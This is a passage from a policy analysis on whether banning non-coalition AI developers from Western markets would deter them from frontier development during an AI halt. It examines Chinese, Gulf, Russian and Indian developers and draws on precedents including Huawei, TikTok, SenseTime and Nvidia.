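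The coalition would have more influence when investors are already nervous. China's STAR 50, an index of technology companies on the Shanghai exchange, has fallen 43% since late July, according to Stan. Z.ai and MiniMax raised their money just before most of that fall. Moonshot and StepFun haven't yet listed, and a ban in the months before a listing might delay it or halve what it raises. Rhodium thinks further expansion of Chinese AI depends on the stock market.

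### Why lower valuations may not make a developer stop

Even a large fall in valuation might constrain a developer's budget without giving it a reason to stop. Only losses that a developer can avoid by stopping count toward the deterrence condition, and investors who value a company at 50 times revenue are paying for its future frontier models. Giving up those models to regain Western customers would also lower its valuation.

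MiniMax's consumer apps brought in 37% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Suppose again that investors value the company in proportion to revenue, and that an agreement would permit all its apps but end all its other sales. MiniMax would then keep 37% of its value if it stopped its frontier programme and 61% if it continued under a ban, so its shareholders would want it to continue.

If the agreement let companies keep selling their existing models, stopping development might be worth more to shareholders than continuing it under a ban from Western markets. That would depend largely on how long investors expected the old models to sell, and on whether companies outside the coalition were still improving theirs.

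### Who would replace the lost investment?

The state could cheaply make up for the lost customers. On the highest assumptions above, a ban would cost MiniMax and Z.ai a combined gross profit of about $280m (RMB1.9bn) a year. Tsing Micro, a much less well-known company, raised more than that in one funding round.

Replacing lost investors would cost far more. Z.ai and MiniMax raised about RMB41bn in July, two-thirds of the national AI fund's entire capital. If a ban reduced what they could raise by 39%, the gap would be about RMB16bn. The Chinese government could afford that, but it is a large sum to find for two companies in a single month. Beijing would also have to change its priorities, because its funds have concentrated on chips. Rhodium forecasts that they will continue to do so, but its forecast is for policy without a Western ban, and officials might respond to one by paying for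 models as well.

State money already seems to be replacing the private money that has left. ChinaTalk describes how Chinese start-ups lost the option of listing in the United States, which had been the usual goal. Venture fundraising fell in 2024 to its lowest level in almost a decade, and state investors came to dominate what remained. They have since led some of the largest AI rounds. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) reports a similar shift: foreign investors are taking part in fewer deals, while Chinese companies and state-linked funds are becoming more important. Restrictions don't explain the whole shift, because slow growth and tight money around the world also contributed.

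State investors are not perfect substitutes for other investors. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, notes a debate in China about how state-backed investment balances risk against innovation. A frontier developer may spend several hundred million dollars on research in six months with no certainty that the next model will sell. An official accountable for public money might prefer a chip factory, which remains as a physical asset even if the investment fails.

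Chinese developers can also reduce the effect of market exclusion by raising money on Chinese stock exchanges. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, where a Western ban on its products would matter less to investors if they expect it to sell mainly at home. In April StepFun dismantled the foreign holding company through which it had raised money abroad, and Moonshot is reportedly considering the same step. But Dir.bg's *Китай изостава в надпреварата за изкуствен интелект* observes that few Chinese start-ups can raise money as DeepSeek can. The fall in the STAR 50 has also made it harder to raise money in Shanghai.

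Large groups such as Alibaba and Tencent have more room to raise money, because they could probably borrow heavily in China against their earnings there. Rhodium finds that Chinese AI firms have relied on share sales and bank loans and have not yet turned to bonds. By contrast, the five largest American cloud companies raised $163bn of net debt in the first half of 2026, mostly by selling long-term bonds.

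### How investors reacted to earlier American measures

Investors have so far kept funding Chinese AI companies despite American restrictions. Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and six months later it raised HK$31.4bn. In June the Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, and in August Alibaba sold about $10.2bn of new shares.

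These cases are weaker evidence than they look. The Entity List doesn't stop Americans from buying Z.ai's services, so investors had no reason to lower their forecasts of its American sales, whereas a ban on its products would directly affect those forecasts. Z.ai's revenue was also growing about fivefold a year, which might have outweighed almost any bad news. The cases still suggest that a government blacklist doesn't deter investors by itself, so a coalition can't count on the stigma of a ban to deter them more than the lost sales would.

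A coalition could also restrict an outsider's funding directly, as well as closing the market to its products. The US Treasury already restricts American investment in some Chinese technology, and a coalition could extend the rule to cover share sales in Hong Kong or loans like ByteDance's. A ban on ByteDance's AI products would give its lenders little reason to refuse it loans, because they care mainly about whether its profits can repay them, and it earns most of its revenue in China. A rule against lending to ByteDance would stop the American banks at once, even if it sold no more AI services in the West. The company would then have to borrow from Chinese banks or other lenders outside the coalition, or build fewer data centres.

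## How dependent on Western customers are AI developers outside China?

AI developers in the Gulf, Russia and India earn little or nothing from selling models in the West, so a ban on those sales alone would hardly affect them. The Gulf states and India still depend on the coalition, because they build their AI on American chips and often with American partners. Russia lost both Western customers and Western chips in 2022, and losing the chips seems to have hurt its developers more.

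| Developer | Owners and funders | Main customers |
|---|---|---|
| G42, United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala; Microsoft and the US investor Silver Lake | Governments and companies in the Gulf and beyond; renters of computing in the US and Europe |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII), UAE | Abu Dhabi government | Users of its free models, including local public services |
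| Humain, Saudi Arabia | The state's Public Investment Fund (51%) and the state oil company Aramco (49%) | Saudi government and companies; foreign renters of computing |
| Sber, Russia | Russian state (just over half) and other shareholders | Russian households and businesses |
| Yandex, Russia | Russian managers and investors | Russian consumers and advertisers |
| Sarvam, India | Venture capital, plus computing that the government subsidises | Indian public bodies and companies |

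### What the Gulf sells in the West

The strongest Emirati models earn almost nothing because they are free. In September 2026 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released the weights, code and training data for its K2 Horizon family of models under a licence that allows commercial use (MBZUAI, 2026). Customers who don't want to run the models themselves can use hosts such as Amazon's cloud and the American chip company Cerebras.

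Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the largest of them 31 points on an index of model ability, against a median of 18 for open models of similar size. In September, the best American models scored above 50 on the same index, and the best Chinese open models scored about 45. The company sometimes revises the index, so small differences mean little, but this gap is wide enough to put K2 Horizon well behind the frontier.

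TII was closer to the frontier in 2023, when its Falcon 180B was one of the strongest open models. It trained that model on up to 4,096 processors in Amazon's cloud. The three models it launched in October 2026 are much smaller, according to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages*. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, handles Emirati Arabic, and the other two transcribe speech and read Arabic documents. A halt would probably permit tools like these, so TII could comply without giving up much of its current work.

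G42 is private, but its listed subsidiary Presight, which builds AI systems for governments and companies, publishes accounts. Presight earned AED3.03bn ($825m) in 2025, of which AED1.17bn (38.5%) came from outside the UAE, according to WAM's *Presight reports 36.9% annual revenue growth in 2025, surpassing AED3 billion* (2026). Contracts in Jordan, Kazakhstan and Albania helped to drive its revenue growth. Of the three, only Albania, a NATO member, looks like a natural coalition member. Even if all of Presight's foreign customers were in coalition countries, losing them would cost it only about AED300m ($80m) a year in operating earnings, at its average margin of 26%. Most of its products might also count as permitted AI, in which case the UAE could recover those sales by joining the coalition.

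Gulf companies sell more computing in the West than models. Core42, G42's cloud business, borrowed $550m from the British bank HSBC in the first half of 2026 to expand in the United States and Europe. It has its European headquarters in Dublin and is building in Italy and France. Humain's plans also rely on Western customers, who would rent chips in Saudi Arabia:

- In October it announced 84 megawatts of new Nvidia computing, 50 of them for an American customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).
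- Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, has a preliminary agreement to take up to half of the first 100 megawatts at a campus that Humain and a partner plan in Neom, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*.
- Amazon's cloud business plans to install up to 150,000 AI chips with Humain in Riyadh and serve customers around the world from there, according to ServerNews' *Humain из Саудовской Аравии инвестировала $3 млрд в стартап xAI Илона Маска*.

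The Gulf sells few AI models in the West, but it increasingly sells computing to Western customers. A ban on foreign AI models would not necessarily affect an American company that rents chips in Riyadh to run its own model. A coalition would probably want to stop such rentals too, because a company from a member country could otherwise use the chips for training that the agreement forbids at home.

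The Gulf could not win back all of this business by joining, because during a halt American developers would no longer need computing for large training runs.

### What the Gulf needs from the United States

The United States already has leverage over G42 because it controls the company's access to American AI chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a Commerce Department rule, has let G42 and Core42 buy the most advanced of these chips without licences since 10 July. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027, and they must reapply to keep it if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then.

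Export control specialists had never seen such a clause and don't know what would satisfy it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Complying could mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that G42's executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about a majority sale. American ownership would weaken one of G42's main selling points in the Middle East and Africa, that a government can run AI on G42's machines and keep legal control of its data. American law lets investigators with a warrant demand data from US companies wherever they store it.

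If G42 went ahead, it would risk sales outside the West to keep its supply of American chips. The talks alone are weak evidence of this, since G42 also wants to raise money. But G42 made a similar choice in 2023 and 2024, when it phased out Chinese equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese companies to reassure Washington. Microsoft then invested $1.5bn in it.

However, Washington has only asked G42 to change its suppliers and perhaps its owners. G42 had good reason to agree because it needed American chips to build more AI. Under a halt, the coalition would ask Abu Dhabi to give up its most ambitious AI work in return for chips that are most useful for that work. Abu Dhabi could still use the chips for permitted AI and existing models, but access to them would be a smaller reward than it is now. Withholding chips to limit what the UAE can build would work better, because its only obvious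 alternative is to buy from China.

Humain would have equally few alternatives. It buys from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, all American companies, and Saudi Arabia doesn't have the export status that the UAE gained in July. Humain's target of 3 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030 is more than six times the combined capacity of all the kingdom's data centres in early 2026, so it still has to buy most of the chips it would need. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes two loans that a Saudi state fund agreed in November to make to Humain. The smaller, worth up to $293m, would pay for chips that draw about 25 megawatts. The larger, worth up to $373m, would pay for power connections for up to 1 gigawatt, about forty times as much, so Humain could have far more grid capacity than it needed if it couldn't buy more American chips.

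The Saudi state is Humain's main source of money, so losing Western customers would not directly threaten the company. Aramco is putting in about $2.6bn of cash during 2026. But the Public Investment Fund wants the companies it owns to rely on it less, and Humain plans to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Listing would be harder if the coalition closed its stock exchanges to AI companies from non-member countries.

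The Gulf states also have some influence over the United States. EnterpriseAM notes that the UAE is a big investor in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and that AI is largely responsible for keeping the American stock market up. Humain invested $3bn in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought it, for a stake that ServerNews puts at about 0.24% of the merged company. Gulf governments therefore have a financial reason to oppose a halt before it begins. Once a halt had begun, their shares in the American developers would probably lose value whether or not they joined it, so the investments would matter less in deciding whether to join.

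### Russia after 2022

Russia is the closest thing to a test of exclusion from Western markets, because Western governments and companies cut most of their ties with its technology industry after the invasion of Ukraine. Governments imposed sanctions while companies withdrew, so the effect of lost sales is hard to separate from the other effects. The histories of Russia's two main AI developers still give some indication of it.

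Sber, Russia's largest bank, develops the GigaChat models. Its Vienna-based European subsidiary collapsed within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and in April 2022 the United States froze Sber's American assets and barred Americans from dealing with it. Net profit fell by 78% that year, to RUB270bn, but recovered to about RUB1.5trn in 2023 and RUB1.7trn in 2025, nearly all from banking in Russia. AI had little to do with the fall or the recovery, but the recovery gave Sber plenty of money to spend on models.

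Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, had more to lose abroad. It was listed on Nasdaq, ran grocery delivery in London and Paris, and had delivery robots on American university campuses. Nasdaq suspended its shares in February 2022, and the American and West European ventures closed. In July 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to local managers and investors for about $5.4bn, far below its prewar value. The parent kept some engineers and a data centre in Finland and renamed itself Nebius, which now hosts Emirati models and may rent computing from Humain.

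Yandex grew quickly at home, with revenue rising from RUB356bn in 2021 to about RUB1.4trn in 2025, while consumer prices rose by roughly 40%. Google stopped selling advertising in Russia in March 2022, which removed Yandex's biggest competitor for advertisers. Developers in a country outside the coalition might benefit similarly from a wider trade war if their government shut out the coalition's companies in return. The gain would be smaller in China because most American AI services are already unavailable there.

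Yandex and Sber both kept building models. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Yandex released a free model with 100 billion parameters, trained for 65 days on 800 Nvidia chips. Both companies launched chatbots in the spring of 2023. In November 2025, Sber released the weights of a GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3. These are large models, but neither company has come close to the leading American or Chinese developers.

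Hardware was the greater obstacle. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and Sber's main AI supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips bought before then. Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, said in 2023 that graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, were the hardest hardware to replace. But Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped about 1,100 advanced AI servers to Russia, worth some $300m. At eight processors each, that would be around 9,000 chips, enough for a serious training run but far fewer than the leading American developers use.

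Russian developers have also used Chinese models. Yandex built one of its main 2025 models by starting from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and training them further. This saved computing power that Yandex might not have been able to buy, although a company with plenty of chips might do the same to save money.

Lost sales can't explain much of Russia's weakness in AI, because neither company ever had a significant Western business in AI models. The chip shortage is a better explanation, but only a partial one. Thousands of engineers left the country, foreign capital disappeared, and high interest rates made borrowing expensive. Russia was also behind before the war. The case shows that a developer with a profitable business at home can keep building models for years without Western customers. Tencent and Alibaba are closer to that position than MiniMax is. The case doesn't show how a ban would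 affect a developer that needs its Western customers.

### India

India's main programme is a state effort to build models for Indian languages and public services. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth about $1.25bn. The mission buys time on AI chips and offers it to developers at a subsidised price. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national model, and it later added about a dozen other developers. Sarvam had raised $41m in 2023, mostly from investment firms with American roots.

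The Indian developer Sarvam launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. They are far less capable than frontier models and are made for the Indian market, where customers include the agency that runs Aadhaar, the national identity system. A ban on Sarvam's sales in the West would barely affect it, but losing Nvidia's chips would stop the programme because India doesn't make a substitute.

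A halt could affect India even though its models are modest. The government gave Sarvam access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If they ran at a third of that speed, the cluster would take about nine days to pass the limit of 10^24 operations in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. India would have to give up training on that scale to join, while American companies could keep running much stronger models they had already trained. Indian officials might see that as protecting the leaders.

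India has far more at stake in Western markets than Sarvam does. Its outsourcing companies, such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, earn most of their revenue in North America and Europe and are building AI into the software and services they sell there. A narrow ban on Indian models would not affect them. But if the coalition adopted a broad import rule like the one Trager and colleagues proposed, the threat could be enough to change the Indian government's mind.

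### Who would be left outside?

The UAE is the most likely of these states to join a coalition led by the United States. It relies on American chips and military protection, and giving up its current models would not be a great loss. But its leaders want to be a major force in AI, and they would have to scale back that ambition considerably. Saudi Arabia is in a similar position but has less favourable access to chips. India is harder to predict. It signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains in February 2026, but it has refused for decades to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory. Western pressure is very unlikely to make Russia join, because the West has already applied most of the pressure it can.

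If the Gulf states and India joined the coalition, China would be the only major developer that a ban could still hurt. The ban would also cost Chinese companies more, because it would close markets where they might otherwise replace Western customers. Under the earlier assumptions for MiniMax, half of its foreign sales outside the United States went to countries that stayed out of the coalition. Each of those countries that joined would increase C, the cost of exclusion in the deterrence condition.

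If the Gulf states stayed out of the coalition, their lost model sales would matter less than the resources they could offer other developers. They could provide electricity, money and the American chips they had already received to any developer that wanted to continue, including engineers leaving American companies. The coalition could stop further chip deliveries, but it could not easily take back the chips already in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi. A coalition of middle powers without the United States would have even less control, because the Gulf states could keep buying chips from Nvidia.

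## What did technology companies do when they lost a major market?

Huawei lost about a third of its sales outside China between 2019 and 2021. India banned TikTok in 2020, and the United States later forced a change in its ownership. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, was on American blacklists during the same years. In the reverse case, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grew quickly while selling little or nothing in mainland China.

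None of these companies stopped developing a technology in order to win back a market. ByteDance made the biggest concession by giving up majority ownership of TikTok's American business, but it kept the technology and could not have done the deal without Beijing's consent. Huawei suffered far more from losing access to chips and phone software than from losing customers for its network equipment.

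### Huawei since 2019

Western governments restricted Huawei's sales and its supplies at about the same time. Australia kept the company out of its 5G networks from 2018. In July 2020, Britain told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Several other European countries later set their own limits.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it, and Google stopped providing its apps for new Huawei phones. A later rule, which took full effect in September 2020, stopped chipmakers anywhere in the world from using American technology to make Huawei's chips.

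Huawei publishes revenue by region every year but combines Europe with the Middle East and Africa (EMEA). The table starts with the 2019 figures in Converge Digest (2020) and ends with the 2025 figures in TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows to 2.2%*. All amounts are in billions of yuan.

| Year | Total revenue | China | EMEA | Asia-Pacific | Americas | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
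| 2019 | 858.8 | 506.7 | 206.0 | 70.5 | 52.5 | 131.7 (15.3% of revenue) |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 598.0 | 180.8 | 64.5 | 39.7 | About 142 (15.9%) |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 413.3 | 131.5 | 53.7 | 29.2 | 142.7 (22.4%) |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 404.0 | 149.2 | 48.0 | 31.9 | 161.5 (25.1%) |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 471.3 | 145.3 | 41.0 | 35.4 | 164.7 (23.4%) |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 615.3 | 148.4 | 43.3 | 36.3 | 179.7 (20.8%) |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 616.2 | 161.4 | 50.1 | 37.2 | 192.3 (21.8%) |

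Revenue from the three foreign regions fell 35%, from CNY329bn in 2019 (38% of total revenue) to CNY214bn in 2021. It has since recovered to CNY249bn, about a quarter less than in 2019. Research spending rose every year and was 46% higher in 2025 than in 2019.

### Which restriction did the damage?

Huawei's revenue fell by CNY255bn in 2021, mainly because of lower phone sales. According to its *Annual Report 2021*, revenue from the consumer business, which sells phones and other devices, fell by CNY239bn, or 49.6%. Revenue from the carrier business, which sells network equipment to phone companies, fell by CNY21bn, or 7%.

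Most of Huawei's lost revenue in 2021 was in China, where no government had restricted its sales. Chinese revenue fell by CNY185bn, or 31%, compared with 25% in the foreign regions. Chinese customers still wanted Huawei's phones, but the company could no longer get enough advanced chips to build them. It had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020 because Honor could not survive without chips either.

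Huawei stockpiled chips before the supply rule took effect, which delayed the rule's impact. Fortune (2021) reports that the buying reduced its cash flow by 61.5% in 2020. The stockpile helps explain why Huawei's total revenue still grew that year.

The loss of Google's software came earlier and hurt Huawei mainly abroad. Google's apps are unavailable in China anyway, so their loss hardly affected Chinese buyers, and Huawei's Chinese revenue grew by 36% in 2019. That year its revenue fell by 14% in the Asia-Pacific region and barely grew in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. KrASIA attributes the Asia-Pacific fall partly to the lost software and partly to the timing of phone companies' investments. No government had banned the phones, but few people in Europe wanted one without Google's apps. By the last quarter of 2020, Huawei was shipping 41% fewer phones outside China than a year earlier.

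The cost of the network bans is harder to estimate. If they caused the entire fall in carrier revenue in 2021, Huawei lost the equivalent of about 2% of its 2020 sales. The true loss was probably larger, because Chinese phone companies were building 5G networks at the time and their orders would have offset some of the lost Western ones. The bans also gave operators years to replace equipment, so Huawei lost this business gradually. TelecomTV's *Huawei's profits slump as it ups its R&D spending* notes that Europe, the Middle East and Africa still provided 23% of revenue in 2022, despite restrictions in several countries.

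A coalition that only closed its market to an outsider's AI would therefore use the weaker of the two measures used against Huawei. The stronger one works like the chip controls Scher and colleagues propose.

### How Huawei paid for more research

Huawei's gross margin was about 38% in 2019. At that margin, the foreign sales it had lost by 2021 would have earned about CNY43bn a year in gross profit. Measured the same way as for MiniMax and Z.ai, the direct funding effect was 33% of Huawei's 2019 research budget, slightly more than the highest estimate for Z.ai. Huawei still spent 8% more on research in 2021 than in 2019.

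Huawei could do so because it held CNY371bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2019, nearly three years of research spending. Its total borrowings also rose from CNY112bn in 2019 to CNY197bn in 2022, and it accepted lower profits, with its operating margin falling from 9.1% to 6.6% over the same period. Selling businesses, including Honor, brought in a large one-off gain in 2021. Huawei's employees own the company through a union committee, so there were no outside shareholders who could object to lower profits by selling their shares.

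Huawei's research spending has continued to rise. In the first half of 2026 it was CNY121.4bn, 25% more than a year earlier and about 26% of revenue, according to Yicai's *Huawei's First-Half Profit Falls by Over a Third on Record R&D Spending* (2026). Net profit fell by 36%, partly because memory chips had become more expensive.

### Did Huawei change?

The network bans reflected a fear that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to spy on other countries or disrupt their networks. Huawei tried to ease that fear. It had let British officials inspect its code at a dedicated centre since 2010, and in 2019 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, offered to license its 5G technology to a Western company so that the West would have its own supplier, but no buyer came forward. The fear was as much about Chinese law and politics, which Huawei could not change, as about the company's conduct.

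Huawei had no obvious way to get off the Entity List. By early 2021, Ren thought it extremely unlikely that Washington would remove the company (Tomás, 2021, *Huawei reports small increase in 2020 sales, profits despite U.S. sanctions*). A company that expects the restrictions to last whatever it does has no reason to concede anything. In the deterrence condition, its C is close to zero even if its losses are enormous, because stopping wouldn't avoid them.

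After US restrictions limited its access to American technology, Huawei spent heavily on replacing what it had lost. It launched its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in 2019, and its *2024 Annual Report* reports more than a billion devices running it. The company says it has designed and mass-produced 381 chip models in the past six years, with other companies doing the manufacturing. Its Ascend chips now compete with Nvidia's in China. Washington wanted to limit Huawei's technology, but the restrictions gave the company a reason to build chips and other Chinese firms a reason to buy them.

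The restrictions slowed Huawei down by withholding things it needed. The company still lacks the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and its revenue took five years to get back near its 2020 record, but it never agreed to stop anything.

### TikTok in India

India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on 29 June 2020, two weeks after a border clash with Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers. The government said the apps threatened India's sovereignty and security and sent users' data abroad without permission.

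TikTok had about 200 million users in India, more than in any other country outside China, but Indian press reports on company filings put ByteDance's revenue there at only about $6m in the year to March 2019. Chinese media put the potential loss from the ban at up to $6bn, which must have included growth that ByteDance expected but hadn't yet achieved. A ban on Chinese AI models could similarly cost their developers much more in expected sales than in current ones.

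Before India banned TikTok, ByteDance had promised to invest $1bn in the country and to store Indian data there. After the ban, it answered the government's questions and denied sharing data with Beijing. In January 2021 the government made the ban permanent, and ByteDance dismissed most of its roughly 2,000 Indian employees. When some Indians found in August 2025 that they could open TikTok's website again, the government said it had not lifted the ban.

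Losing India had no visible effect on ByteDance's finances. The company told its staff that revenue had grown by 111% in 2020, to $34.3bn. It doesn't publish its research spending, but it kept hiring and expanding in other countries. Instagram and YouTube launched short-video services in India within three months of the ban, and returning became worth less to ByteDance each year.

### TikTok in the United States

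ByteDance had much more to lose in America. The Financial Times reported that TikTok's American sales were about $16bn in 2023, or 13% of the group's roughly $120bn in revenue. The United States was more important to TikTok's growth abroad than to the group's revenue.

Donald Trump first tried to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business in August 2020. That same month China added the technology behind personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed a licence to sell TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer. American courts then blocked Trump's ban. Over the next few years ByteDance offered to move American users' data to servers run by Oracle and to let outsiders inspect its software. It said it had spent more than $1bn on this plan, but officials in Washington did not think the plan was enough.

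In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it by 19 January 2025. The law also barred the buyer and ByteDance from continuing to cooperate on the recommendation algorithm. Reuters reported the same month, citing four unnamed people, that ByteDance would rather close the app in America than sell it with the algorithm, which was essential to its other products. Douyin, its Chinese video app, uses much the same technology.

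ByteDance held that position until the deadline. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and TikTok went offline in the United States on the night of 18 January. It returned within a day because Trump, who was about to take office again, promised not to enforce the ban. He then postponed enforcement repeatedly. Banning an app with some 170 million American users was politically difficult, and each postponement gave ByteDance more reason to believe that holding out would bring better terms.

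ByteDance's deal over TikTok's US business needed China's approval. A deal was close in April 2025, but China withheld approval after Trump announced new tariffs. The two governments agreed on a framework that September at trade talks in Madrid, and a Chinese official said it would include licensing the algorithm. ByteDance signed the agreement in December and completed it in January 2026.

| | What happened under the final deal |
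|---|---|
| Ownership | ByteDance cut its stake in the new American venture to 19.9%, just below the law's 20% limit |
| Data | The venture controls American users' data, which Oracle stores |
| Algorithm | ByteDance still owns it and licenses it; the venture retrains it on American users' data |
| Sales | ByteDance kept a role in advertising and online shopping in America |
| Technology outside America | No change |

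ByteDance gave up a lot of control, especially over moderation and data. But the licence looks hard to reconcile with the law's ban on cooperation on the algorithm, which suggests that Washington also made concessions. ByteDance kept the technology, which it had refused to give up when it risked losing the whole American market.

The concession did nothing to limit AI development. ByteDance spent more than $20bn on data centres and other equipment in 2025, while negotiating. If a coalition accepted a similar arrangement for AI, with local owners and data storage, a Chinese developer could regain its Western customers and continue its frontier programme at home.

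### SenseTime on two blacklists

SenseTime became known for facial recognition and sold much of it to Chinese cities for surveillance. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put its Beijing company on the Entity List, accusing it and other Chinese firms of helping to repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime denied this. In December 2021 the Treasury added the company to a list of Chinese military-industrial firms, which barred Americans from buying its shares.

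The two lists threatened SenseTime's supply of American technology and its access to American investors. They did not stop Americans from buying its products, though few Americans had ever bought them. The company earned most of its revenue in mainland China, and its foreign customers were mainly in other parts of Asia and in the Middle East.

The second list came just as SenseTime was about to sell shares in Hong Kong. The company postponed the sale, relaunched it a week later without American buyers, and raised HK$5.8bn, close to its original target. Much of the money came from Chinese investors that had agreed in advance to buy, several of them state-backed. This is direct evidence that Chinese money can replace American money in a share sale of that size. Z.ai's sale in July 2026 was more than five times as large, so replacing American money at that scale would be harder.

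| Year | Revenue | From generative AI | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RMB3.0bn | Not reported | RMB1.9bn |
| 2021 | RMB4.7bn | Not reported | RMB3.6bn |
| 2022 | RMB3.8bn | RMB0.4bn | RMB4.0bn |
| 2023 | RMB3.4bn | RMB1.2bn | RMB3.5bn |
| 2024 | RMB3.8bn | RMB2.4bn | RMB4.1bn |

SenseTime's revenue fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023, mainly because Chinese cities ran short of money during and after the pandemic and bought fewer surveillance systems. The company cut its research spending by about a seventh in 2023, then raised it to a new high in 2024.

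Generative AI, which includes training and running models for customers, provided 64% of SenseTime's revenue in 2024, up from about 10% two years earlier. The company moved away from the work that the American government objected to, but Chinese cities' budgets and the boom that followed ChatGPT explain the shift better than the blacklists do. The American government didn't remove SenseTime from either list in return.

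The company has lost money every year since it listed and depends on investors, so it resembles MiniMax or Z.ai more than Huawei does. Its shares had lost most of their value by early 2024, but it sold new ones several times in 2024 and 2025, as investors were willing to buy shares in a blacklisted company once it had a fashionable product.

### American companies without China

American AI companies have gone without China, one of the world's largest markets, for years. Google closed its mainland search engine in March 2010. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT there, and in July 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers from its API. Anthropic doesn't sell there either, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to Chinese-controlled companies in other countries. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars,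 when its annualised revenue was about $5bn.

| Company | Position in mainland China | Earlier revenue | Later revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Does not offer its services | About $2bn annualised, end of 2023 | Over $20bn annualised, end of 2025 |
| Anthropic | Does not offer its services | About $1bn annualised, end of 2024 | About $9bn annualised, end of 2025 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | No search engine since 2010; sells advertising to Chinese exporters | $162bn in 2019 | Over $400bn in 2025 |
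| Nvidia | Restricted since October 2022 | $27bn in the year to January 2022 | $216bn in the year to January 2026 |

Google had little to lose when it gave up its mainland Chinese search site in 2010. Analysts put its Chinese sales at a few hundred million dollars a year, against total revenue of about $24bn. It had given in to Beijing in 2006 by launching a censored version of its search engine. It stopped censoring results after a cyberattack that it traced to China, and gave up the site as a result. In 2017 and 2018 it worked on another censored search engine, Dragonfly, but dropped it after employees protested.

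Nvidia made $7bn, or 26% of its revenue, in China (including Hong Kong) in the year to January 2022. When the US government banned sales of its best AI chips there in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower ones that met the rules, and it did so again after the government tightened them a year later. By the year to January 2025, its sales in China had grown to $17bn, though their share of its revenue had fallen to 13% because sales elsewhere grew faster.

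In April 2025 the American government restricted the slower chips too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5bn. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15% of its Chinese sales of those chips in return for licences, but the Chinese government discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. In August 2026 Nvidia still forecast revenue growth for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre sales from China.

To stay in China, a large market, Nvidia changed the product it sold there, paid a fee, and lobbied the US and Chinese governments. But it continued to develop its best chips for other markets.

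Losing China did not slow these companies, because demand elsewhere was growing faster than they could meet it. Losing Western markets may hurt Chinese developers more, because customers in the United States, Europe and their allies spend more on software than customers in China do. OpenAI's growth without China is therefore weak evidence that Moonshot could grow similarly without the West.

### When did a company give way?

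The companies conceded most when a government asked for something specific and the company could comply without losing its main technology.

| Company | Sales at stake | What it conceded | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 38% of revenue in 2019, counting all foreign regions | Code inspections; an offer to license 5G | Its research programme, which grew |
| TikTok, India | Very little revenue, but 200 million users | Promises about data, which India rejected | Everything outside India |
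| TikTok, United States | About 13% of ByteDance's revenue | Majority ownership and control of data | The algorithm and a share of the business |
| SenseTime | Few American sales; access to American investors | Nothing in return for removal from the lists | Its research programme, after one cut |
| Google | A small share of revenue | Censored search from 2006 to 2010 | Its technology |
| Nvidia | 26% of revenue in the year to January 2022 | Slower chips for China; a share of sales | Its best chips for other markets |

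ByteDance could negotiate over ownership and data, and Nvidia over sales terms, because each could make concessions and keep the rest of its business intact. A coalition that wanted a halt would ask developers to give up the technology itself, and not only in the coalition's markets. ByteDance was reportedly ready to lose $16bn a year in sales rather than hand over one algorithm, even though its future did not depend entirely on that algorithm.

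A company also needed to believe that the government would keep its promises. The TikTok law set out what ByteDance had to do and promised that the app could stay if it complied, while Huawei received no such offer. Delay helped companies when the restricting government had voters or customers who would miss the product. In India, where rivals quickly replaced TikTok, ByteDance's bargaining position got worse.

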